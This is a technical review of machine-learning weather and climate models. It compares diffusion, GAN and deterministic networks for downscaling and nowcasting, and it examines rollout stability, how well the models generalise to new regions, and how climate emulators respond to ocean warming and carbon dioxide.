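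In February 2024, the downscaled ensemble had a better CRPS at weather stations than its coarse input for temperature and wind near the ground. It had no advantage higher up, where the fine grid matters less. At a lead time of six days, the spectra of its members matched those of ECMWF's 30 km ensemble at small scales for most variables, with a slight mismatch in the height of the 500 hPa surface.

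The network needed a second round of training to reproduce extremes. The usual noise levels hide mainly fine detail, so it rarely had to generate a whole storm from pure noise. In forecasts of Hurricane Idalia in August 2023, this first version missed the lowest pressures and strongest winds. After further training with much stronger noise, the distributions of both came close to those in the 30 km ensemble, though peak winds were slightly too weak. But the ensemble is itself a forecast from the same physics-based model, so agreement with it is evidence that the network imitates that model well. A 30 km grid is also too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core.

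### Deterministic and generative networks on the same rain

Two studies trained generative and deterministic networks on the same task and scored them against observations. In *Assessing Diffusion and Rectified Flow Models for Multivariate Statistical Climate Downscaling*, Esquivel-González, González and colleagues (2026) downscaled ERA5 data from a 1.5° grid to daily temperature and rain at 2.5 km over the Canary Islands, which rise steeply to 3,715 m. They trained on 1990–2010 and tested on 2013–2022.

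The deterministic networks matched the observed temperature spectrum about as well as the generative ones, but their rain fields had far too little variability at all scales. A diffusion model came closest to the observed rain spectrum. A model based on rectified flow, a relative of diffusion that moves from noise to data along nearly straight paths, did better than the deterministic networks but still had too little variability.

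One network had the opposite problem. It predicts a chance of rain and a range of amounts for each grid cell, and the researchers then draw a value for each cell independently. Its rain spectrum flattened at the finest scales, a sign of grid-scale noise. It still had the best Brier score for the heaviest 1% of rain, because a score computed cell by cell does not measure this noise. Its typical error in the heaviest daily rain also looked small, partly because large errors of opposite sign in neighbouring cells cancelled.

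The diffusion ensemble improved rain probabilities only modestly. Its samples are probably too alike. If they varied as much as the real weather could, averaging 50 of them would cut the RMSE by almost 30% compared with a single sample, but averaging reduced the combined error for temperature and rain only slightly.

Choosing when to stop training also mattered. As the diffusion model trained longer, its RMSE on the validation years kept falling while its errors in the highest and lowest 2% of values grew, so picking the version with the lowest RMSE would have made the extremes less accurate. The team instead picked versions using a combination of the two errors, which also improved the deterministic networks.

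In *Generative and deterministic deep learning models comparison for fine-scale precipitation retrievals*, Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026) estimated rain over France on a 1 km grid from satellite infrared images, whose pixels are about 6 km wide there. They compared the estimates with radar data for 2019. The table shows results for a deterministic network trained on squared error, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained against a second network that learns to tell generated maps from real ones, and the better of two diffusion models.

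| Estimate | RMSE (mm/h) | Correlation with radar | Average error where radar showed 50 mm/h or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 1.50 | 0.51 | −62 |
| GAN | 1.65 | 0.36 | −65 |
| Diffusion, one sample | 1.83 | 0.19 | −71 |

The generative models had much more realistic spectra and produced heavy rain about as often as it occurred, while the deterministic networks rarely exceeded 50 mm/h. But the diffusion model put most of its heavy rain in the wrong places. Where violent rain fell, it underestimated the rain by more than the deterministic network did (last column).

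Some of this is unavoidable with random draws, because even a perfect draw's correlation with the truth is only the square of the best guess's. A best guess at 0.51 would imply 0.26 for a perfect draw, but the diffusion model reached only 0.19. The average of 50 diffusion samples also had an RMSE of 1.64, against 1.54 for the deterministic network retrained on the same smaller dataset, so the diffusion model lost some real skill as well.

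Both kinds of network are limited by the information in infrared images. Thunderstorms have high, cold cloud tops, and the diffusion samples for one such case stayed close to the observed rain. Widespread rain is harder to identify because its cloud tops look like those of the dry clouds that thunderstorms leave behind. For widespread rain, the samples scattered rain with little relation to the radar observations.

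### Against a regional physics-based model

*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) compares a diffusion model with WRF, a widely used regional physics-based model, in downscaling ECMWF forecasts of two extreme Swiss storms to 1 km. The forecasts were made one to three weeks ahead. The 2018 event was a series of thunderstorms that kept triggering new ones, and the 2021 event was a long-lived rotating storm.

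The diffusion model was trained only on fine maps of observed summer rain, not on coarse forecasts. To downscale a forecast, the method adds enough noise to hide everything finer than about 200 km, and the model then removes the noise and fills in new detail. The same trained model can therefore downscale forecasts from any system.

The table gives the improvement in CRPS over the long-term average for that season, where 1 would be a perfect forecast.

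| | 2018: 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 2021: 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, 50 members | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| The same, with diffusion detail | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| WRF, 3 members | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The best method changed with the event and the lead time. Lima and colleagues suggest that WRF did well in 2018 because its time steps of a few seconds can follow storms that change quickly, and that the coarse forecast already captured the steadier storm of 2021. Two events are too few to establish this. WRF's score for 2018 three weeks ahead was higher than its score one week ahead, and higher than the 0.17 of ECMWF's ensemble started on the day of the event, so luck probably played a part. The team also picked WRF's three members to cover the driest, middle and wettest of the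 50 forecasts, so they are not a random sample. Both cases were chosen for being extreme, which favours methods that tend to produce heavy rain.

The diffusion results are more consistent. In all six cases, the added detail brought the spectrum closer to the observed one but left the CRPS almost unchanged. It also improved a score that compares the forecast and observed fractions of each 15 km square with heavy rain. The diffusion model needed 10 to 20 minutes for 50 members, while WRF took about 24 hours per member.

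### Moving to a new region

Fine-scale training data exist for only a few regions, so developers want to train a model in one place and use it in another. In *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models*, Saccardi, Pierzyna and colleagues (2025) trained three models to go from ERA5 to a 5.5 km reanalysis over Central Europe: CorrDiff, its regression alone, and an ensemble of networks trained on the CRPS. They tested all three over Iberia and Morocco and over an area they call Northern Scandinavia, whose coordinates mostly cover Finland, Belarus and western Russia.

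CorrDiff's CRPS for temperature rose from 0.43 K in its training region to 1.20 K in the south and 1.10 K in the north-east, and its CRPS for eastward wind rose by 60 to 70%. CorrDiff beat the CRPS-trained ensemble on every variable in its training region but did worse than the ensemble on every variable in both new regions. The model that performs best where developers have data may not be the best elsewhere.

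Some errors were present even at home. Saccardi and colleagues calculated the divergence of the wind,

$$\delta = \frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial v}{\partial y}$$

which is negative where air flows together and, near the ground, must rise. The spectra of $u$ and $v$ closely followed the reference, but the spectrum of $\delta$ was clearly off, even at long wavelengths. Taking a derivative magnifies errors in short waves, which explains part of this. The error at long wavelengths suggests that the models also misrepresent how the two wind components vary together. A downscaled wind map can therefore look right and still imply rising air in the wrong places.

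The team then added a term to the loss that compares the logarithms of the spectra and gives the most weight to short wavelengths. In the training region, this made the plain regression's spectra more accurate than CorrDiff's, and adding a diffusion step brought no noticeable further improvement. In the new regions it usually helped a little, but errors stayed far above those in the training region.

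Other studies suggest that the training region matters more than the type of network. *RainShift* (2025) found that GANs and diffusion models both beat a deterministic network on rain in unfamiliar regions and differed little from each other, while the region itself had the largest effect. In early tests, matching the distribution of the new region's coarse rain to that of the training region greatly improved the results. In *RainAtlas* (2026), the spatial structure score of corrective diffusion trained only on European data fell by 12.5% in unseen regions, compared with 3.8% when it was trained on several regions together.

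*Evaluating Cross-region Generalization for Wavelet-Diffusion Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) reports a milder result: a diffusion model trained only on Oklahoma stayed competitive in five other parts of the United States. Its coarse inputs were block averages of the same radar maps it had to reproduce, so it only had to add detail, whereas the models in the European study also had to learn how one reanalysis differs from another in each place. The Oklahoma model was also compared with weak baselines, which included two simple interpolation methods and a version of the same model trained on all six regions.

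### Whether the detail is in the right place

Detail in random positions can still have a realistic spectrum and a good spread, so these two properties are not enough to show that generated detail is useful. Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting*, tested this directly on nowcasts, forecasts of rain for the next hour or two made from radar images. They ran LDCast, a diffusion model, and STEPS, an older method that moves the current rain along its estimated path and adds noise, on 20 rain events in Belgium with 50 members each.

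Both ensembles did well by the usual measures. Their spread was close to their error at nearly all scales above 5 km. The researchers then built a scrambled copy of each ensemble. Each scrambled member kept the ensemble mean, the original member's distribution of rain amounts and the spectrum of its departures from the mean, but the positions of those departures were random.

To compare the originals with the copies, they measured how much of the actual error of the ensemble mean a combination of the members' departures could reproduce:

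$$\cos\gamma = \frac{|p|}{|e|}$$

Here $e$ is the error map and $p$ is the closest match to it that the departures can form. A value of 1 would mean that the departures contain the whole error pattern. The scrambled copies scored almost the same as the originals, both on this measure and on one that compares rain over neighbourhoods of different sizes. The members added almost no information to the ensemble mean about where the forecast would be wrong.

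Such an ensemble is still useful to an engineer who needs to know how often a storm will overload a drain, but it is of little use for deciding which of two neighbouring towns to warn. LDCast was trained in another region and not retrained for Belgium, which may have made its forecasts worse, but STEPS did not have this disadvantage and did no better.

Another check is to average many samples and compare the result with the deterministic forecast they were built on. If the generated part is only random texture, it cancels and the average returns to that forecast. Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting*, applied this to a model that refines a 4 km Korean rain nowcast to 1 km. The average of 30 members stayed clearly different from the original forecast. Local increases and decreases together amounted to about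 40% of the forecast rain, but the total changed by only 4%, so the model was mostly moving rain around. The average also had a lower error against radar than the original forecast.

The average of CorrDiff's samples, by contrast, was about as accurate as its regression, as expected when the regression is a good estimate of the mean. The Korean forecast is deliberately sharp, so it is not a good estimate of the mean, and part of the gain probably comes from replacing it with a smoother average. The diffusion model also takes the recent radar images as input, so it can correct systematic errors in the forecast.

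Park and colleagues counted a pixel as an alarm when at least 30% of the model's 30 members exceeded the heavy-rain threshold. In two damaging storms in 2023, the model caught 38 to 47% of the heavy-rain pixels that the original forecast had missed and kept about 95% of those it had caught. It raised false alarms on less than 1% of the pixels that the original forecast had correctly left clear. But heavy rain is rare, and if it covers 1% of the map, a false-alarm rate just under 1% would produce nearly as many false alarms as there are heavy-rain pixels.

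## Learned models in climate simulation

Forecasters can check a rain nowcast against radar within two hours, but nobody can check a climate simulation that way. The simulation has to get the statistics right, including the trend over decades and the response to warmer oceans or more carbon dioxide. It also takes far more six-hour steps, about 67,000 for 1979 to 2024 compared with 40 for a ten-day forecast. An error of 0.001 K per step, too small to notice in a forecast score, would add up to about 1.5 K in a year if nothing opposed it.

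Training rarely targets these statistics. Beucler and colleagues note that most climate emulators are trained to minimize weather error over a few days at most. While training ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, its developers ran eight five-year simulations after each pass through the data. The version with the lowest weather error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate. Developers can therefore run long simulations during training and choose a version by how accurate its climate is.

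### How fine-scale errors can spread

Many early learned weather models failed when researchers ran them for months. Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023) proposed a single cause for these failures in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*. In their tests, the values in FourCastNet, GraphCast and the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather grew without limit. The second version of FourCastNet, SFNO, and Pangu-Weather with longer time steps kept running. Single maps from both looked plausible, but averages over ten simulated years did not. Pangu-Weather had strong average winds at jet-stream level over the equator, where they should be close to zero.

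Their explanation starts with spectral bias, which leaves errors in the short waves from the first step. Waves of different lengths exchange energy in a turbulent flow, so the error spreads to longer waves over the following steps. The simulation then stays stable but drifts into a wrong climate if the large scales lose energy, or blows up if they gain it.

The remedy, FouRKS, has three parts. One is an extra term in the loss for waves shorter than a threshold:

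$$L = \sum_t \left\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_{k\ge k_T}\bigl(A_k(x_t)-A_k(\hat{x}_t)\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state, $\hat{x}_t$ the forecast, $A_k$ the amplitude at wavenumber $k$ averaged over latitudes, $k_T$ the threshold (30 or 40) and $\lambda$ a weight of 0.8. The method also borrows from numerical solvers by having the network estimate the rate of change four times within each step and combining the estimates, which slows the growth of errors. Every two simulated days, it readjusts the network's last two layers until the spectrum of the short waves matches the training data's average.

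Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method's parts on a simplified two-layer atmosphere that has a jet stream and storms but no poles. The solver alone slowed error growth for about 30 days, but the forecasts were unphysical by day 60. The extra loss term alone gave a correct spectrum after one step, but errors grew faster than in the unmodified network. The two together also failed by about day 60. With the regular readjustment added, the simulation ran for 300,000 days with accurate average winds. A correct spectrum after one step therefore does not guarantee a correct climate. The matching spectrum at the end of the long simulation is weak evidence of accuracy because the method imposes it. The average winds are a more independent check.

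A version trained on ERA5 simulated ten years, but with only three variables, a 2° grid and no seasons. The paper calls spectral bias the universal cause of instability, but acknowledges that GraphCast's fine-scale error stays constant and that something else may cause its instability.

### Sharp models that blow up and smooth ones that do not

Later tests support that concession. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) ran eight models for two years from 1 January 2024. Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM, a coupled atmosphere and ocean emulator, did not blow up. Pangu-Weather lost its seasonal cycle and settled into an unchanging state, probably because its network has no input for the time of year. In AIFS, the height of the 500 hPa surface blew up near the poles within 50 days. The ensemble version of AIFS, whose members are sharper, blew up earlier.

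Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, studied FourCastNet 3, which keeps its fine detail. They ran it 20 times from dates in 2021, and every run blew up, 18 of them within a year. The warning sign was a loss of hydrostatic balance. For the layer between an upper level 1 and a lower level 2, the mismatch between thickness and temperature is

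$$r = \frac{R_d}{2}\,(T_1+T_2)\,\ln\frac{p_2}{p_1} - (\Phi_1-\Phi_2)$$

where $T$ is the temperature adjusted for moisture, $p$ the pressure, $\Phi$ the geopotential and $R_d$ the gas constant of dry air. The first term is the thickness that the temperatures imply, and the second is the thickness that the model predicts. The global mismatch passed a fixed threshold, equivalent to about 16 m of height, at least 58 days before each run failed. At that point the typical run's global temperatures were still within about 0.1 K of ERA5. The imbalance was largest in the tropical lower stratosphere and showed up even in the average over the whole tropics, so it was not just a fine-scale fault.

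The team's correction leaves the network unchanged and starts only when the mismatch passes the threshold. It then moves the upper-level heights at most a tenth of the way towards balance at each step. It also limits abnormal tropical winds in the stratosphere and abnormal surface temperatures. All 20 corrected runs from 2021 lasted two years, as did 20 more from 2023. Without the height adjustment, none of the 2021 runs lasted that long.

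The table compares the strength of storm systems in the two-year runs from 2021. It gives the variance of 500 hPa height on time scales of two to six days, relative to ERA5.

| Model | Two-year run without correction | Northern storms | Southern storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 (corrected) | Blows up | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| SFNO | Stable | 0.795 | 0.845 |
| Aurora | Stable | 0.694 | 0.850 |
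| AIFS | Finite, but too warm | 0.616 | 0.446 |

SFNO and Aurora were stable without help, but at the shortest wavelengths their winds had less than half of ERA5's energy. Smoothing may help keep them stable by removing small errors before they can grow, though the comparison cannot prove this because the models also differ in many other ways. The comparison does show that blur and instability are separate problems, and that a model can be made stable without losing detail.

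Chattopadhyay and colleagues' account fits FuXi better. FuXi amplified fine-scale energy before it blew up, and the hydrostatic correction did not prevent the blow-up. The model also lost geostrophic balance, and its surface temperature and mass drifted.

Five corrected runs of FourCastNet 3 lasted 50 years, but the climate they simulate has no warming trend. The model receives no information about the ocean, so its inputs don't reflect global warming. By 2023 to 2025, ERA5 was already warmer than the simulations.

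### GenCast over a season

GenCast, another sharp model, failed in its tenth month in Wang and colleagues' tests. Antonio (2026) ran its 1° version for four months, starting on 1 November of each year from 1994 to 2024, and found no obvious drift, although Hatanpää and colleagues had reported instability beyond two weeks on the 0.25° grid. GenCast does not simulate the ocean, so Antonio supplied sea-surface temperatures in two ways. One set of runs kept November's departures from normal for the whole winter, which a real forecast could also do. The other used the temperatures that actually occurred, to isolate the atmosphere's response. Antonio compared GenCast with SEAS5, ECMWF's physics-based seasonal forecasting system, using 20 ensemble members for each.

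GenCast reproduced much of the rainfall pattern of a strong El Niño and a strong La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific, even though ocean temperatures matter little for the 12-hour forecasts it trained on. The table gives the correlation between forecast and observed near-surface winter temperatures after removing the warming trend.

| Region | GenCast, November's ocean departures | GenCast, observed ocean | SEAS5 |
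|---|---|---|---|
| Tropics | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Northern extratropics | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Southern extratropics | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

With November's departures in sea temperature, GenCast's probabilities were little better than the long-term average. With the observed ocean, its temperature probabilities were about as reliable as those of SEAS5. Its spread therefore stayed realistic over about 240 steps. The missing ocean was a larger problem than any loss of atmospheric detail. Much of the high correlation in the middle column comes from air over the sea, whose temperature closely follows the supplied sea temperatures. Over land, where GenCast has no information about soil moisture, the correlation was often low.

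### Three designs for climate emulators

Climate emulators usually receive the sea-surface temperature at every step, which keeps the simulated seasonal cycle realistic. ACE2, a deterministic emulator of this kind, has 450 million weights, a 1° grid, eight vertical layers and six-hour steps (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024). It conserves dry air and moisture exactly and simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing. It produces tropical cyclones and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of storms that moves slowly eastward around the tropics, without being programmed to.

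A deterministic emulator need not blur into a featureless average over 67,000 steps, because its training loss covers only a short period, over which most of the waves that a 1° grid can represent are still predictable. The grid cannot represent waves shorter than about 220 km.

The version of the hybrid model NeuralGCM used in recent climate tests runs on a 2.8° grid, is trained with a CRPS loss and uses random fields to vary its output. A separate network turns the coarse state into 1° maps, constrained so that the fine temperature and rain average back to the coarse values. The fine detail is therefore added by downscaling and does not affect later steps of the simulation.

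Nvidia's *Climate in a Bottle*, or cBottle, uses a diffusion model to generate a possible state of the atmosphere from the date and the monthly sea-surface temperature. A second diffusion model can refine the 100 km map to a few kilometres. Because each state is generated independently of earlier ones, errors cannot build up and the simulation cannot drift or become unstable. For the same reason, a storm in one map has no connection with the map an hour later.

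This distorts variability over longer periods. If a month consists of 240 independent maps, one every three hours, its average varies by only about 6% as much as a single map ($1/\sqrt{240}$). Real weather persists for days, so real monthly averages vary much more. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, describe a partial remedy that links the random noise behind successive maps:

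$$z_t = \phi\, z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\phi^2}\;\epsilon_t, \qquad \phi = 2^{-1/8}$$

Here $z_t$ is the noise for map $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise. The noise correlation halves every eight maps, or 24 hours. If the weather had exactly the same correlation over time, monthly averages would vary about 31% as much as single maps. The correlated noise makes the maps change smoothly, but the developers do not expect them to follow the laws of motion. The variability of monthly averages also depends on the half-life the developers chose.

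### The intercomparison project

AIMIP, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, copies a test that climate modellers have used since 1989. Each model simulates the atmosphere from October 1978 to December 2024 using the observed sea-surface temperature and sea ice. In the first phase, Henn and colleagues compared eight learned models with one another and with CM4, a physics-based climate model. The learned models were trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014, and the last ten years of the simulation were used for testing. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises steadily, so a network could use it to infer the date and memorize when past El Niños occurred.

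Most of the learned models had smaller average errors than CM4, though they trained on the same reanalysis that served as the reference. They also responded to El Niño about as well as CM4 or slightly better. Their day-to-day variability was typically 2 to 10% too low, except for rain. Daily swings that are 5% too small mean about 10% less variance, so there is some blur, but it is modest. Part of the blur may come from the ocean data, which are monthly averages and lack daily changes.

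The project also raised the sea-surface temperature everywhere by 2 K and by 4 K, and the results diverged. In physics-based models, land then warms more than the ocean. The table leaves out NeuralGCM's 2.8° output, which comes from the same simulation as the 1° version.

| Model | Type | Recent warming, 2015–2024 | Land when the ocean warms by 2 or 4 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (1°) | Hybrid, probabilistic | Captured well | Warms more than ocean |
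| DLESyM | Deterministic | Captured well | Warms more than ocean |
| ArchesWeather | Deterministic | Captured well | No extra warming |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Generative | Captured well | No extra warming |
| ACE2.1 | Deterministic | Too weak | Cools in places |
| cBottle | Generative | Too weak | Cools in places |
| MD-1.5 | Generative, monthly steps | Too weak | Cools in places |

ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen are the most informative pair to compare, since the second adds generated residuals to the first. ArchesWeatherGen tended to have the smallest shortfall in daily variability of any model. Both models still failed to reproduce the extra warming over land, so restoring the missing variability did not correct the response to a warmer ocean. Across the table, sharp and smooth models appear among both the successes and the failures.

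DLESyM's result needs caution because the model had trained on the first year and a half of the test period. It also fills in ocean temperatures over land, and the project warmed those as well, so its inputs may have indicated that the land should warm. ACE2.1's weak trend probably arises because the model could not use carbon dioxide as an input. A similar version that received it did reproduce the historical warming.

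### A uniformly warmer ocean

In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang (2025) looked more closely at why the responses differ. He compared ten-year runs of ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle with and without 2 K of extra ocean warming, using the physics-based model AM4 as the reference.

The learned models simulated the response of rain to warming well. Global rainfall rose by amounts close to AM4's, and ACE2 and NeuralGCM made wet regions wetter and dry regions drier. The heaviest tropical rain increased by 3.1% per degree in ACE2, 3.8% in NeuralGCM, 4.5% in cBottle and 4.6% in AM4. Zhang suggests that a network can learn the necessary relationships from today's weather and apply them in a warmer world. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and tropical rain increases sharply once a column of air contains about 50 mm of water. However, the agreement with AM4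 is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. In the learned models, the threshold for heavy rain rose too little, which increases rain, and the wettest columns intensified too little, which reduces it.

ACE2 and cBottle also lacked the extra warming over land and the strong warming of the tropical upper troposphere, where rising air releases heat as its vapour condenses. Their jet streams did not strengthen as AM4's did. NeuralGCM reproduced all three responses, and Zhang attributes this at least partly to its solver, which keeps winds and temperatures consistent. But NeuralGCM became unstable with one set of warmed ocean temperatures, and on three types of Nvidia processor it drifted until it failed.

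cBottle's energy balance was the most serious failure. When the ocean warmed, the simulated planet reflected so much less sunlight that it gained energy overall. If the ocean could respond, it would keep warming without limit. Yet when Zhang warmed only patches of ocean, cBottle lost energy to space, as it should. Patches resemble El Niño events in the training data, while uniform warming resembles nothing there. The same network with the same resolution gave a stable response in one case and a runaway response in the other, so the unfamiliar input, and not missing detail, is the likely cause.

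### Separating the ocean from carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature have risen together in the historical record, so a network trained on it cannot separate their effects. This may explain why NeuralGCM's stratosphere cooled strongly in Zhang's test, although only the ocean had changed. In the real world, carbon dioxide is the main cause of stratospheric cooling.

Beucler and colleagues describe two versions of ACE2, both trained on simulations from SHiELD, a physics-based model. The first was trained on simulations of recent decades. When researchers gave it the observed ocean warming but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, its warming trend was far too weak. The second was trained on climates that had fully adjusted to normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It reproduced an unseen climate with tripled carbon dioxide well, including the heaviest rain. But after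 a sudden quadrupling, its atmosphere jumped to the fully warmed state within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed. This jump violates conservation of energy.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes training data designed to break the link. It consists of nine five-year SHiELD simulations with the same ocean temperatures but different carbon dioxide levels, which jump at intervals:

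$$X(t) = 2^{\,n(t)}X_0$$

where $X_0$ is a reference concentration and $n(t)$ sets the number of doublings. An emulator trained on a mixture of these and the older simulations separated the two effects much better on combinations it had not seen. It also needed about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier version. Beucler and colleagues credit the wider range of conditions in the data.

### Forecasts from a climate 15 to 20 years old

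The climate has already changed enough since the models' training period to affect present-day forecasts. In *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, Landsberg and Barnes compared December–February land temperatures forecast by SFNO and Pangu-Weather with ERA5. For 2020 to 2025, SFNO was 0.35 K too cold at two days ahead and 0.45 K too cold at nine days. Pangu-Weather was too cold by 0.26 K at two days and 0.07 K at nine. Averaged over land, both models' forecasts resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier. A forecast that repeated the temperature from nine days before had no such lag.

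The errors in the nine-day forecasts can also be roughly split into cold bias and blur. The hottest tenth of SFNO's temperatures was 0.91 K too cold, while the coldest tenth had almost no error. Landsberg and Barnes attribute this difference to a shortage of modern heat in the training data. But a blurred forecast also narrows the range of temperatures, which makes hot days too cool and cold days too warm by similar amounts. A uniform cold shift of about 0.45 K plus a narrowing of about 0.45 K at each end gives errors of −0.90 K for the hottest days and zero for the coldest, close to the measured values. Pangu-Weather's errors of −0.34 K and +0.12 K fit a cold shift of 0.11 K and a narrowing of 0.23 K. Errors in the hottest and coldest tenths of two-day forecasts, where averaging removes little, would help to decide between the explanations.

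Blur cannot explain ACE2's errors. For 1996 to 2010 it was 0.35 K too cold on average, and the error was largest on the coldest days, the opposite of what blur would produce. The error was also largest in the regions and seasons that have warmed most. ACE2 received observed carbon dioxide and ocean temperatures, and its training data included both earlier and later years. Its simulated climate was still biased towards the average of its training data, so this bias can appear even when a model does not have to extrapolate.

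Learned models make larger errors when they start from a warmer climate. Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026), in *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, started four models from the climates of 1955 and 2023 and from a simulation of 2049. In the 2049 case, GraphCast cooled towards its training climate, mostly over northern land. GenCast, a generative model that produces sharp detail, did worst. It developed a warm bias over the southern oceans and had lost nearly all its skill by day ten. AIFS and NeuralGCM drifted least. GenCast's result shows that realistic detail does not ensure that a model will work in an unfamiliar climate.

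Regular correction can help weather forecasts keep up with a changing climate. In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Aurora with ERA5 data from 1969 to 2022. The uncorrected model's temperature errors were larger in periods when temperatures differed more from those of 1959 to 1968. This is only an association, because the observations behind ERA5 also changed greatly over those decades.

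Their method leaves Aurora's original weights alone and adds two corrections. One adjusts the network's last stage in a small set of directions that strongly affect forecast error, so the correction varies with the weather. The other keeps a running map of the errors that remain:

$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,b_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,r$$

where $b$ is the map, $r$ the latest error and $\alpha$ the speed of updating. For six-hour forecasts, the method cut the mean squared error of the 500 hPa height by 59%, of temperature 1.5 km up by 9% and of the eastward wind at that level by only 1%. It depends on a steady supply of verified forecasts, so it can keep a weather model current but cannot correct a simulation of 2080. It also lowers a squared error, which does not by itself restore detail.

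### Whether the missing fine scales matter

The loss of small-scale structure arguably matters little for climate. Conventional climate models also use grids of around 100 km and represent storms and clouds with approximate formulas. In the test with tripled carbon dioxide, ACE2 matched the heaviest rain of the 100 km SHiELD model better than a 400 km version of SHiELD did, though the comparison used maps averaged onto a 4° grid. The worst failures in the warming tests also involve large-scale patterns, and finer detail would not have fixed them. AM4 gets these patterns right on a 100 km grid, and NeuralGCM, which has the coarsest grid of the three learned models in Zhang's test, came closest to AM4.

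Beucler and colleagues note that small turbulent exchanges between clouds and the surrounding air largely control how clouds respond to warming, and clouds strongly affect how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. An emulator trained on coarse data from today's climate learns the average effect of these exchanges today. If warming changes that effect, the training data will not include the change.

Current tests can hardly detect this kind of error. The reference models are too coarse to simulate the exchanges, and they disagree about how clouds will change. An emulator that copied SHiELD perfectly would copy its cloud errors too. A better test would train the same emulator on two sets of simulations covering the same range of climates, one from a 100 km model and one from a kilometre-scale model averaged to that 100 km grid. If the two emulators responded differently to warming, the difference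 would show that the small scales matter for climate even though neither emulator can represent them.
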